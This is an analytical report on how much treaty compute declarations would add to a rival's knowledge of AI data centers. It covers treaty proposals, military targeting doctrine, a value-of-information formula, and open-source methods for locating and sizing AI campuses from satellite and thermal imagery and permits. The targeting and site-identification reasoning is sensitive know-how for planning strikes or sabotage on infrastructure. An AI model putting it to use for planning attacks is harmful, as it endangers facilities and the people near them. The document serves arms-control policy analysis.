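# How much AI compute declarations would add to what satellites and open sources already show an attacker

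## What is an AI compute declaration, and why might it help an attacker?

An AI compute declaration is a formal statement in which a state or company lists its AI computing sites and chips for another state or an inspectorate. Most detailed proposals for treaties on advanced AI rely on one. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to build the most capable models, and inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than they can track algorithms or data. But a list of a country's most valuable computing sites might also help a rival that wanted to bomb or sabotage them. How much it would help is less clear, because anyone can already learn a lot about such sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and governments also have their own intelligence services.

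### Chips, power and campuses

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, that training and running AI models requires. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of them; Google, AMD and Huawei design others. Because the chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that dates from 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A chip twice as fast in that format counts as two. Frontier hardware means the newest AI chips, in numbers large enough to train or run the most capable models.

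Electric power is the other common measure of a site. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

An AI campus is a group of neighbouring data center buildings that hold AI chips and share an owner or operator. For example, in March 2025 the developer Crusoe announced a plan for eight buildings with a total of 1.2 gigawatts of power at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which it is building for Oracle and OpenAI. If all of that power reached the computing equipment, it would run about 900,000 H100s. Cooling and other overheads use some of the power, but newer chips perform more computation per watt than the H100, so the campus's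 capacity could well be higher than 900,000 H100-equivalents.

### Why verification starts with a list

Suppose two governments that don't trust each other agree to limit the training of very large AI models. Each wants to know that the other's chips are doing only permitted work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, divides this task into parts. A verifier has to check that computing power is being used as declared and that those uses obey the rules. The verifier also has to check that the declarations leave nothing out, such as secret work at a known site or at one that nobody reported.

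Inspectors need a country's declaration to search for missing sites, because without it they have no list to check sites against. If they find a large data center that the country left out of its declaration, they have found a violation, or at least something the government must explain.

The list also makes it possible to count a country's chips. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, governments report where their AI chips are, count the chips at each site and keep the register up to date. Inspectors then visit the sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Scher and colleagues add a second check, in which chip makers and distributors hand over their sales records and officials compare them with the register. If the records showed a million chips delivered to a country and the register held 950,000, inspectors would know that they had 50,000 to look for.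 They could not work this out from intelligence reports alone, because those identify known sites but don't give a total number of chips.

This is why so many proposed agreements include such a register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds a register of chip locations in seven of them. In its model of how a treaty would begin, governments bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when they join, and detection deals with the rest. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a treaty could rely mainly on searching for secret data centers, because an owner can hide AI chips among ordinary computers.

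Older arms agreements began the same way. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 exchanged inventories of their capital ships, with tonnages. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws a parallel with AI because inspectors in both fields must check nationwide inventories of equipment with civilian and military uses while protecting sensitive information.

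### What existing texts require

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI systems far more capable than people. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and brings nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. The draft sets a very low declaration threshold, the computing capacity above which a site must be declared. It covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would submit a register within 120 days, renew it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

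The register would go to a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. It would pass everything it received, including inspection results, to the United States and China, and could not filter or withhold any of it. Other members would have no right to the full information. The same authors sketch an earlier, milder stage in which the two countries exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems.

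Baker and colleagues offer a framework rather than a treaty text, and leave much to the negotiators. Organisations would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, but policymakers would set the precise threshold and might choose hundreds of thousands. A full account of use would contain a laboratory's models, data and code, so Baker and colleagues want special hardware that lets a verifier test this material without taking it away. They consider ownership less sensitive, but note that the same technology could protect those declarations too.

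Two rules show what governments have asked of companies so far. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the federal government. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, or roughly 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

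The European Union's rule is still in force, but its purpose is to save energy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a Commission regulation of 2024, operators must report every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, about what 400 H100s draw, whether or not it holds AI chips. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The reports go into a European database, but the Commission publishes only aggregates, not figures for single sites.

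| Text | Location | Capacity | Chip numbers | Building details | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, full treaty | Yes | No separate item; follows from chip types and counts | Type, quantity, connections between chips, serial numbers where available | Not listed | Larger training runs, in advance; inspectors may also require workload declarations |
| Scher and colleagues, earlier stage | Yes | Yes | Left open: only the hardware that runs each system | Not listed | Purpose and capabilities of each system |
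| Baker and colleagues | Exact contents left open | Left open | Left open; a register of single chips would help but is not essential | Optional checks of building design | Yes: models, data and code, under technical protection |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | No separate item | Number and identity of chips | Not listed | Separate registers, from a summary to a full training record |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes | Total computing power | Not required | Not required | Not in the cluster clause |
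| EU energy reporting | Municipality | IT power, server and storage capacity | Not required | Floor area | Type of data center, not workloads |

Location is the most consistent item across declarations, but its precision varies. The EU rule requires only the municipality. Scher and Thiergart point out that future chips able to report their own position might reveal only a general location, which could be enough to show that the chips had not left the country. An on-site inspector, however, needs an address.

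Building details are the rarest item, and no text in the table requires an owner to state where in a building the chips are or how power and cooling reach them. The closest is an optional measure in Baker and colleagues, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare a facility's design with the actual building to check for hidden rooms. A treaty that adopted this measure would give foreign inspectors plans of the site. There is a precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union had a separate classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons.

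How much a declaration helps an attacker depends as much on who receives it as on what it contains. Reports under the American order went to the companies' own government, and European reports go to national authorities and the Commission, so a rival would have to steal them. Under the treaty proposals, by contrast, the rival, or an inspectorate in which it has a say, would have a right to the information.

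### The worry and the first reply to it

A government planning to cripple another country's AI industry in a crisis would want a complete, accurate and up-to-date list of sites. Intelligence services seldom produce such a list, but the MIRI register would come close. It would cover small clusters as well as large campuses, inspectors would have checked it, and a false entry would breach the treaty. The 90-day renewals and notices of transfer would keep it current. A party could withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, but its rival would keep the list, which would remain useful because data centers do not move.

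This draft treaty would also allow members to take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" where there is credible evidence of a violation, normally after milder measures. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips into declared facilities is that other parties could disable them more easily. A state that signed would therefore be helping others find its chips so that they could enforce the treaty, and would have to trust them not to use the knowledge for anything else.

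In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) follows the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in arguing that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also expose the other's weaknesses, which the first side might exploit in a later crisis or war. To confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, details of how the chips are connected, and records of how heavily the owner used them. This information could show the monitor where a country's computing bottlenecks lie and which facilities do national security work. The monitor could also combine it with satellite images and power data, and re-examine it years later with better tools.

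Much of Daley's list concerns continuous monitoring, and a bare register of sites and chip counts would reveal much less. His argument still applies to a bare register in one respect, because fear alone can do damage. A state that expects to be targeted will restrict what it declares. The other side will then be less sure that it has seen everything and will ask for more intrusive access, which will seem to confirm the first state's suspicion.

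The usual reply is that large data centers are visible anyway. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large AI data centers are, because sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to detect from their size and power draw, and many appear in public reports. Baker and colleagues concede in a footnote that an adversary could use declarations of ownership to choose military targets, but answer that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They add that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger.

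The nuclear comparison shows that hostile governments will sometimes accept this risk, but not that the risk is equally small for data centers. Missile silos are hardened against attack, and in the Cold War each side had other forces, such as submarines, that could answer a strike on its bases. An ordinary data center has neither protection. Daley himself thinks the arms control analogy is useful for method but weak on strategy, because some nuclear agreements rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, which might be absent in a race for a lasting lead in AI.

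The argument from visibility is better, but it applies only to the location of the largest sites. A rival that can see a campus from orbit may still not know how many chips it holds, which buildings matter most or who uses them. The argument is also weaker for smaller sites, and the MIRI threshold would include clusters that fit in a single room.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No public record shows any two states exchanging compute declarations. In August 2026, Daley examined a hypothetical declaration regime between the United States and China, which in his view would make sense only if both governments valued early warning more than secrecy.

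*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States has since announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, following a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

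None of these subjects requires either side to list its computing sites. Scher and colleagues imagine a staged path that begins with a joint declaration on responsible AI by the two heads of state and limited declarations about hardware. In the second stage, the two sides would exchange data center locations and capacities every year. Washington and Beijing have a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither has announced a plan to declare its chips to the other.

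## What must an attacker know, and how is the gain from a declaration measured?

A government that received a rival's compute declaration could compare it with what it needed to know for an attack and what it already knew. The United States publishes much of its military doctrine on choosing targets, so it is fairly easy to describe in general terms what an attacker needs to know. Other countries may categorize this information differently, but their planners need much the same information.

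### The parts of a target picture

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that commanders might act against. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines the term more widely, to include any area, structure, object or person that a commander could act against to create an effect. The American definition emphasizes function, which is hard to judge for data centers because they look much alike from outside whatever they do.

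A planner first has to know that a site exists and where it is. For data centers, this knowledge stays accurate for years, although the owner can move the chips.

It is harder to establish what a site does, how busy it is and whether it is working at all. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes these functional characteristics as hard to discern, because planners mostly cannot observe them and may have to speculate. A large building with heavy cooling equipment might hold AI chips or a cloud company's ordinary servers. If it holds AI chips, they might be training a new model or answering customers' questions.

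A site's relative importance depends on the attacker's aim, and Air Force doctrine treats no site as important merely because it exists. A rival trying to stop one training run would look for the campus running it, while one trying to reduce a country's total computing capacity would rank campuses by their chips. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also have planners ask how soon losing a site would reduce the whole system's output, how long repairs would take, and whether another site could take over the work. Planners can answer the last question only if they know about the other sites. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make the whole list ineffective. An attacker with a broad aim, such as reducing total capacity, would therefore value a declaration's completeness.

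Planners also want to know a site's size and construction, how well its walls and roof would resist an attack, and how its essential parts are arranged. Satellite images show the outside, and most of the proposed declarations would add nothing about the inside.

After an attack, planners have to find out what it achieved. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes physical damage from functional damage, and a first report on a strike often rests on a single source. Air Force doctrine illustrates the difference with the 1991 Gulf War, when American attacks on key points of Iraq's electrical network cut off power with little destruction. Later in the campaign, American forces destroyed many power plants anyway, partly because figures showed that Iraq still had a lot of generating capacity. The destruction hampered civilian recovery after the war. A chip count is also a capacity figure. It could help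 a rival estimate how much hardware had been inside a damaged building, but not whether the surviving chips had power or were doing useful work.

### Missiles, cyberattacks and insiders

An attacker planning a missile strike needs the target's location, some confidence about what the building does, and enough knowledge of its structure to predict the damage. The location need not always be very precise. RAND's *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study of whether public maps and images help attackers, modelled an attack on a large piece of infrastructure and found that fairly rough position data hardly reduced the expected damage. If the same holds for a large AI campus, declaring its location slightly more precisely than satellite images show it would help an attacker little, but declaring which buildings held the frontier hardware could help much more.

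To plan a cyberattack, an attacker needs to know who operates the computers, how the systems store and transmit data, and where they are weak. The street address hardly matters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list much the same features for what they call virtual targets. A register of places and chip numbers contains almost none of this information, but if it also named each site's operator or main user, a rival would know whose networks to study.

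Sabotage by an insider requires a person who already has access, as well as detailed, recent knowledge of the site's interior and security. Outsiders seldom find that knowledge in public sources, and no proposed declaration would supply it, but an employee or contractor could. A declaration might still help an attacker earlier, by showing which of several similar sites was worth the slow and risky work of recruiting someone. An insider could also tell a rival what a building was used for, which would leave the rival less to learn from a declaration.

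### A formula for the gain

Decision theorists measure the worth of a piece of information by asking how much better its owner can choose with it than without it. Applied to a declaration, the value of information is:

V = E_D [ max_a E( U(a, s) | B, D ) ] − max_a E( U(a, s) | B )

Here *a* is an action open to the rival, such as attacking a particular group of buildings or none, and *s* is the set of facts the rival is unsure of, such as which buildings hold frontier hardware. *U(a, s)* is how well action *a* turns out for the rival if the facts are *s*. An analyst could measure it in buildings reached or H100-equivalents disabled, or could subtract the cost of weapons and the harm from retaliation. *B* is the baseline and *D* is the declaration. *E* is the probability-weighted average, given whatever is to the right of the vertical bar, and *max_a* means the rival picks the action with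 the highest average.

The term after the minus sign is what the rival expects from its best choice with the baseline alone. The term before it is what the rival expects from its best choice if it reads the declaration before choosing. The rival can't know the contents in advance, so *E_D* averages over everything the declaration might contain, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the baseline.

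Suppose ten buildings look alike from outside, three of them hold frontier chips, and the rival has the means to reach three buildings. If it chooses at random, each choice has a 3 in 10 chance of being right, so it expects to reach 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 frontier buildings. If a declaration names the three frontier buildings, it reaches all of them, so V is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 buildings.

The gain changes a great deal with the rival's means and with how the chips are spread:

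| Buildings with frontier chips, of ten | Buildings the rival can reach | Expected frontier buildings reached, choosing blindly | With a declaration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A declaration doesn't help the rival reach more frontier buildings if all ten buildings hold frontier chips, because the rival cannot choose wrongly, or if the rival can reach all ten, because it doesn't need to choose. In both cases, the rival still learns something from the declaration. With three frontier buildings, the gain is largest when the rival can reach exactly three, because it can then reach them all only if it chooses every one correctly.

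A rival able to reach all ten would still save effort by leaving seven alone, which would count as a gain if *U* included the cost of weapons. The owner would gain too, since seven buildings would survive. *V* measures the rival's benefit, which can differ from the harm to the declaring state.

V, the rival's gain from a declaration, is zero if the rival would act the same way whatever the declaration contained, even if it included many new facts. V can't be negative as long as the rival judges the declaration's reliability correctly, because the rival can always ignore it. But a rival that trusted a false declaration could do worse than if it had never seen one.

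### RAND's test of public maps and data

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US federal agencies began removing maps, images and other geographic data from public view. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and image analysis to the American military, asked RAND whether such material helped attackers. For each dataset, RAND asked whether it was useful for choosing a target or planning an attack, and whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere. These questions are a rough version of the formula, because data that is no use to an attacker cannot improve its choices, and data it can easily get elsewhere is already part of its baseline.

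The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published geographic information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive. They also searched more than 2,000 other websites and sampled over 300 alternative sources, including companies, universities, local governments and private citizens.

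RAND's map specialists first estimated that 493 of the 629 datasets, or 78 percent, were relevant to an attacker. They had not yet talked to the colleagues who had worked through hypothetical attacks. After the two groups reviewed the datasets together, they rated only 36, or about 6 percent, as potentially useful, and none as so important that an attack would be impossible without it. Most of the 36 helped only to locate a site, and about a fifth could help in planning an attack.

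RAND then looked for other sources of the same information. The position of one offshore oil platform, for example, was on commercial nautical charts and a county government's map, and a scuba-diving magazine had a picture of it. After this comparison, four datasets, or 0.6 percent, still seemed significant enough to need a closer look. The agencies had already withdrawn all four or put them behind passwords. They had also withdrawn 35 others, none of which RAND considered that significant.

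RAND explains the result by distinguishing choosing a target from planning an attack on it. Information that helps an attacker choose and locate a site is abundant, while details of its layout, weak points and current security are scarce. Most items in the proposed compute declarations help with choosing, so they might add little. Chip counts don't fit this pattern well, because they help a rival choose between sites but are much harder to find than an address. RAND makes a similar exception for information that reveals weaknesses few people know about, such as a choke point in a power grid. A declaration showing that a modest-looking building holds a large share of a country's newest chips would come close to revealing such a weakness.

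A third test in the study compares the security gained by withholding data with the harm to people who use it. For example, nautical charts show oil platforms so that ships don't hit them. By the same reasoning, a government might accept giving a rival some additional information in return for a treaty it could verify.

### From terrorists to states

The two tests work for any attacker, but the percentages describe American public data from 2002 and 2003 and can't be applied to a declaration. RAND mostly looked at datasets one at a time and did not study what an attacker might learn by combining sources. It also left out confidential company data, classified material and cyber information. A declaration would be confidential, and a rival would want it mainly because it combined facts about many sites in one list.

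About 40 percent of the 70 datasets that RAND rated as having low or medium significance were tools for analysing and comparing sites. RAND thought such tools could help an attacker find the best target, but saw no compelling evidence that attackers looked for the best one. In its view, attackers tend to "satisfice", or settle for a good enough result, and if one site is too hard to learn about, they attack another or use a cruder method.

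RAND included hostile governments among its possible attackers, but this reasoning fits a terrorist group better than a state that wants to cripple a rival's AI industry. In the example of the ten buildings, an attacker that needs to reach only one frontier building has a 71 percent chance of success if it picks three buildings at random. A declaration raises this to 100 percent, a gain of 29 percentage points. An attacker that needs to reach all three frontier buildings has less than a 1 percent chance without the declaration, so it gains more than 99 points, over three times as much.

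States also know more before any declaration is made, though how much more varies from one rival to another. RAND expected that attempts to hide information from a government with spies and good images would often fail. This applies better to a site's location than to its contents, as does the argument that large data centers are visible anyway.

RAND was confident that attackers had other sources largely because they could visit most American sites and look. Observation from outside reveals less about a data center than about a bridge, because the chips can't be counted from there. RAND expected secondary sources to be more valuable where direct observation was impossible or too risky. So for a state, a declaration's locations would probably score lower on uniqueness than RAND's datasets did, and its chip counts would probably score higher on usefulness.

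### New facts and confirmation

A declaration could give a rival a new fact, such as the existence of a site it had never heard of, or confirm something it already suspected. If satellites and open sources already show the rival a lot, much of the declaration will be confirmation, which can still be valuable.

A declaration adds less when the rival already has a good idea of which buildings hold frontier chips. Suppose again that three of ten buildings hold them, but the rival has studied the buildings' power and cooling and is 90 percent sure of each of three particular buildings. If it attacks those three, it can expect to hit 2.7 frontier buildings. A declaration would raise that to 3, a gain of 0.3, compared with 2.1 when the rival had to pick three buildings at random.

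The remaining gain can still decide whether an attack takes place. For example, a rival considering an attack on a single building might put the benefit of destroying frontier hardware at 10 and its losses from attacking, including likely retaliation, at 8. If it is 70 percent sure that the hardware is there, it expects a benefit of 7, which is less than its losses, so it holds back. If a declaration confirmed that the hardware was there, the attack would be worth 10 − 8 = 2, and the rival would go ahead. Before the rival reads the declaration, V is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

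Now suppose the rival was 90 percent sure from the start that the building held the hardware. It would attack without any declaration, because it expects a benefit of 9 for a cost of 8. A declaration could change its mind only by showing that the hardware was elsewhere. The chance of that is 10 percent, and calling off the attack would save the rival a cost of 8, so V is 0.8. A declaration can therefore make an attack on a suspected building more or less likely, depending on how sure the rival was beforehand and how sure it needed to be to attack.

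American doctrine suggests that planners often need a good deal of information. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff rules, a target is ready only when there is enough intelligence to meet operational and legal requirements. A commander may also ask the intelligence agencies to review a target that carries a high risk of mistaken identity or may have both civilian and military uses. Many data centers could fit this description. The review is optional because the agencies lack the capacity to review every target. Confirmation from a declaration could shorten this work and free analysts and satellites to look for undeclared sites.

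How much time a declaration saved would depend on how far the rival trusted it. RAND observed that a published latitude and longitude might mark the center of a site, its front gate or some other point, and thought a prudent planner would at least spot-check such data. A planner would have more reason to check a list written by an adversary, who might have left things out or moved the chips since. If inspectors had visited the sites and sampled the chips, they would already have done much of this checking, so the inspections that make a declaration credible enough for a treaty would also make it more useful for choosing targets.

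## Which AI campuses can outsiders already find?

Nearly every proposed compute declaration would include site locations, which are also the easiest item for outsiders to find. The best public evidence of how easy comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes an online catalogue of large AI data centers. Its researchers use commercial satellite images and other sources, most of them public, and explain their methods in detail. A hostile government could do the same, so the catalogue shows the minimum that a well-organised rival could know without a declaration.

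In early December 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. It counts neighbouring buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, so each entry roughly corresponds to an AI campus. The smallest have under 50 megawatts and the largest more than 1,000. Five sites, four in the United States and one in Malaysia, account for about a quarter of the total power.

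### From a news story to a set of buildings

Epoch AI's researchers usually begin their search by reading company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. They say they first heard of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, while the Stargate campus in Abilene was already in an older Epoch list of computing clusters. They find some sites by accident. While looking into Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

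When a news report names only a city or county, the researchers have to search satellite images of the area. The Amazon reports pointed to Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers scanned much of the county on Google Earth and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could be data centers, and they confirmed the find by matching the buildings to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Large companies tend to repeat their designs, so each campus an analyst identifies makes the owner's other campuses easier to recognise.

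From above, a long, pale, flat-roofed building might also be a warehouse or a factory. Epoch's researchers look for three outward signs that together point to a modern AI data center:

- Cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the machinery for removing it usually extends outside the building. It appears as rows of rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls.
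- Backup generators. These are usually diesel engines in rectangular housings, lined up beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to the electrical grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. In China and some other countries, a rectangular building often covers it, though the cables still show.

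Each sign is less reliable on its own. A substation next to a data center might serve a neighbouring factory. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects designs like this to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

If the images are inconclusive, the researchers use AI tools to search for documents, which often give a more precise address. Permits are the most useful. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments put the paperwork online. The permit lists at least the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, in which case the generators' total capacity roughly matches the site's planned power. This estimate is becoming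 less reliable because the largest AI campuses increasingly have much less backup than that. Permit applications often also include the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and sometimes blueprints.

Permits also show what a company intends to build, sometimes before construction starts. A register of installed chips would not include these plans. So in the United States, a rival can learn about a campus from public records earlier than it would from a declaration, although plans change and some permitted buildings are never finished.

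After finding a site, the researchers follow its construction in satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers ten metres of ground, enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer. The researchers use the number and size of the fans to estimate a site's IT power and, less reliably, how many chips it holds.

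### How much of the world's capacity Epoch has found

Epoch estimates that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. A year earlier the figure was 15 percent, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A July estimate, reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and a September estimate, on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, show how the share grew.

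| Date | Sites in the catalogue | Estimated share of world AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than a dozen | 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 96 | 46% |

Epoch calculates the share by comparing the capacity of the sites it has catalogued with its estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. Both numbers are uncertain, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the December figure runs from 30 to 79 percent. Within that range, Epoch would be missing between 21 and 70 percent of the world's capacity.

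Epoch leaves out many sites by choice, so the other 54 percent should not be read as hidden. It gives priority to the largest sites, mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024, and adds planned ones only after construction has begun. It also knows it is missing many data centers of less than 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of computing capacity. No news report, rumour or database mentions some of these smaller sites, though they may still have a sign on the gate and a permit on file at the town hall.

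Ownership figures support this reading. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If their share was the same a year later, and every chip in Epoch's catalogue belonged to one of the five, they would still own 71 − 46 = 25 of the 54 missing percentage points, or nearly half. The real number is probably higher, because the catalogue includes large sites with other owners, such as SpaceX and Huawei. The five companies don't generally conceal their buildings, though they may be discreet about their customers. Google publishes a directory of its data center locations.

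Epoch's coverage tripled in about a year without any new treaty or change in the law. A government with more analysts and a bigger budget for images could have found more sites, though the work would probably have become harder. Between September and December, Epoch added ten sites, but its share rose by only two percentage points. This must be partly because the world's stock of chips was also growing and some newly listed sites were still under construction. It may also mean that the remaining capacity is in smaller places.

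### When images contradict announcements

A rival that has located a campus also wants to know whether it is finished and running. Companies often announce this, but not always accurately. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares public statements about two sites with images of them. The trained imagery analyst who wrote it had also worked on Epoch's catalogue.

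One site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the data center company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt facility with 20 data halls in October 2024. Images from May 2024 show construction yards on the land, before any official announcement of the location. In October, Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it.

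Khazna's later statements were less reliable. On April 21, 2025, it said that the building's "steel structures" were complete, but a high-resolution image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. In October 2024, the company said that the facility would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase. The first date was optimistic, since data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

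A rival that believed the early announcements would have expected a working data center in Ajman more than a year too soon. It could have corrected the mistake for very little money, because most of the images in the study are free.

The other site is Colossus, the data center xAI, Elon Musk's company, built in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. Anyone who had estimated the site's generating capacity from the permits alone would have put it far too low. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from that October shows 12.

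Public sources on Colossus were unusually detailed. The local utility had published a satellite image labeling two of the substations with their capacities. An FAS analyst found a third substation in later images, estimated from its size that it could supply about 150 megawatts, and confirmed the figure with a utility statement. Epoch used the site's cooling equipment to estimate its power at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, a broad range that includes the published capacity of 300 megawatts.

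Ordinary images are more useful for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, because little changes on the outside once the builders leave. FAS notes that parked cars show only that staff are probably there.

### What heat adds

Thermal satellites could fill part of this gap, because they measure heat instead of reflected sunlight. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which escapes through roofs, chillers and electrical equipment. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which takes thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to tell one building from the next and probably to pick out large pieces of equipment.

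The best public example comes from the satellite's predecessor, HotSat-1, which failed in December 2023. SatVu later released a HotSat-1 image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports SatVu's claim that the image shows which substations and cooling systems were under load and which parts of the site were dormant. The space industry publication Payload says such images could show investors when a data center first starts up, perhaps before its owner announces it.

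These are a seller's claims about its own product, and FAS lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research, but the physics is simple enough. Without such images, an attacker would find it hard to judge from a distance how busy a site was. A declaration that only listed chips would not show this either, since chips can sit unpowered in a warehouse or a half-finished hall. A rival with good thermal images could therefore know more about a site's activity than it would learn from the declaration.

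A bitcoin mine and an AI data center that draw the same power give off about the same amount of heat, so an analyst would need other evidence to tell them apart.

### The sceptics and the Horinger campus

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As FAS summarises their case, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. Scher and Thiergart thought that cooling equipment might distinguish AI data centers from others, but expected that a government could disguise the difference fairly easily.

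Two years later, part of this scepticism still holds. Satellites cannot see chips through a roof, and FAS agrees that images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Even in Madison County, the researchers knew which county to search from a news report. But analysts have become much better at estimating power from the outside and at judging which buildings probably hold AI chips. The strongest test so far is in China, where analysts had fewer documents to work from.

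Huawei, the largest Chinese developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, using commercial satellite images and public documents. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, so they used the cooling equipment to infer what the buildings held. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. Because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power per unit of space as the industry average, Cottier and Bye concluded that this zone's buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling, for which they estimated a combined IT power of 286 megawatts.

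They then looked for signs that these buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans have coloured blurs, or "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning while the satellite takes the picture. Judging by these signs, three of the four buildings were already working in August 2026.

For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page cites a local government announcement that the building had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch allowed three more months for installing servers and estimated that the building would start operating in late December. The page also uses other Chinese publications for details such as the reported occupancy rate of server racks in the district and the planned number of processors in another building. It dates the start of land clearing to October 2023, after an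 official ceremony.

Outsiders could establish where the campus was, when Huawei built it, which parts probably hold AI chips, roughly how much power those parts have and whether they are switched on. They know much less about who uses the chips and how many there are. Epoch estimates that the campus holds the equivalent of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Epoch has seen one report that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but has not confirmed it.

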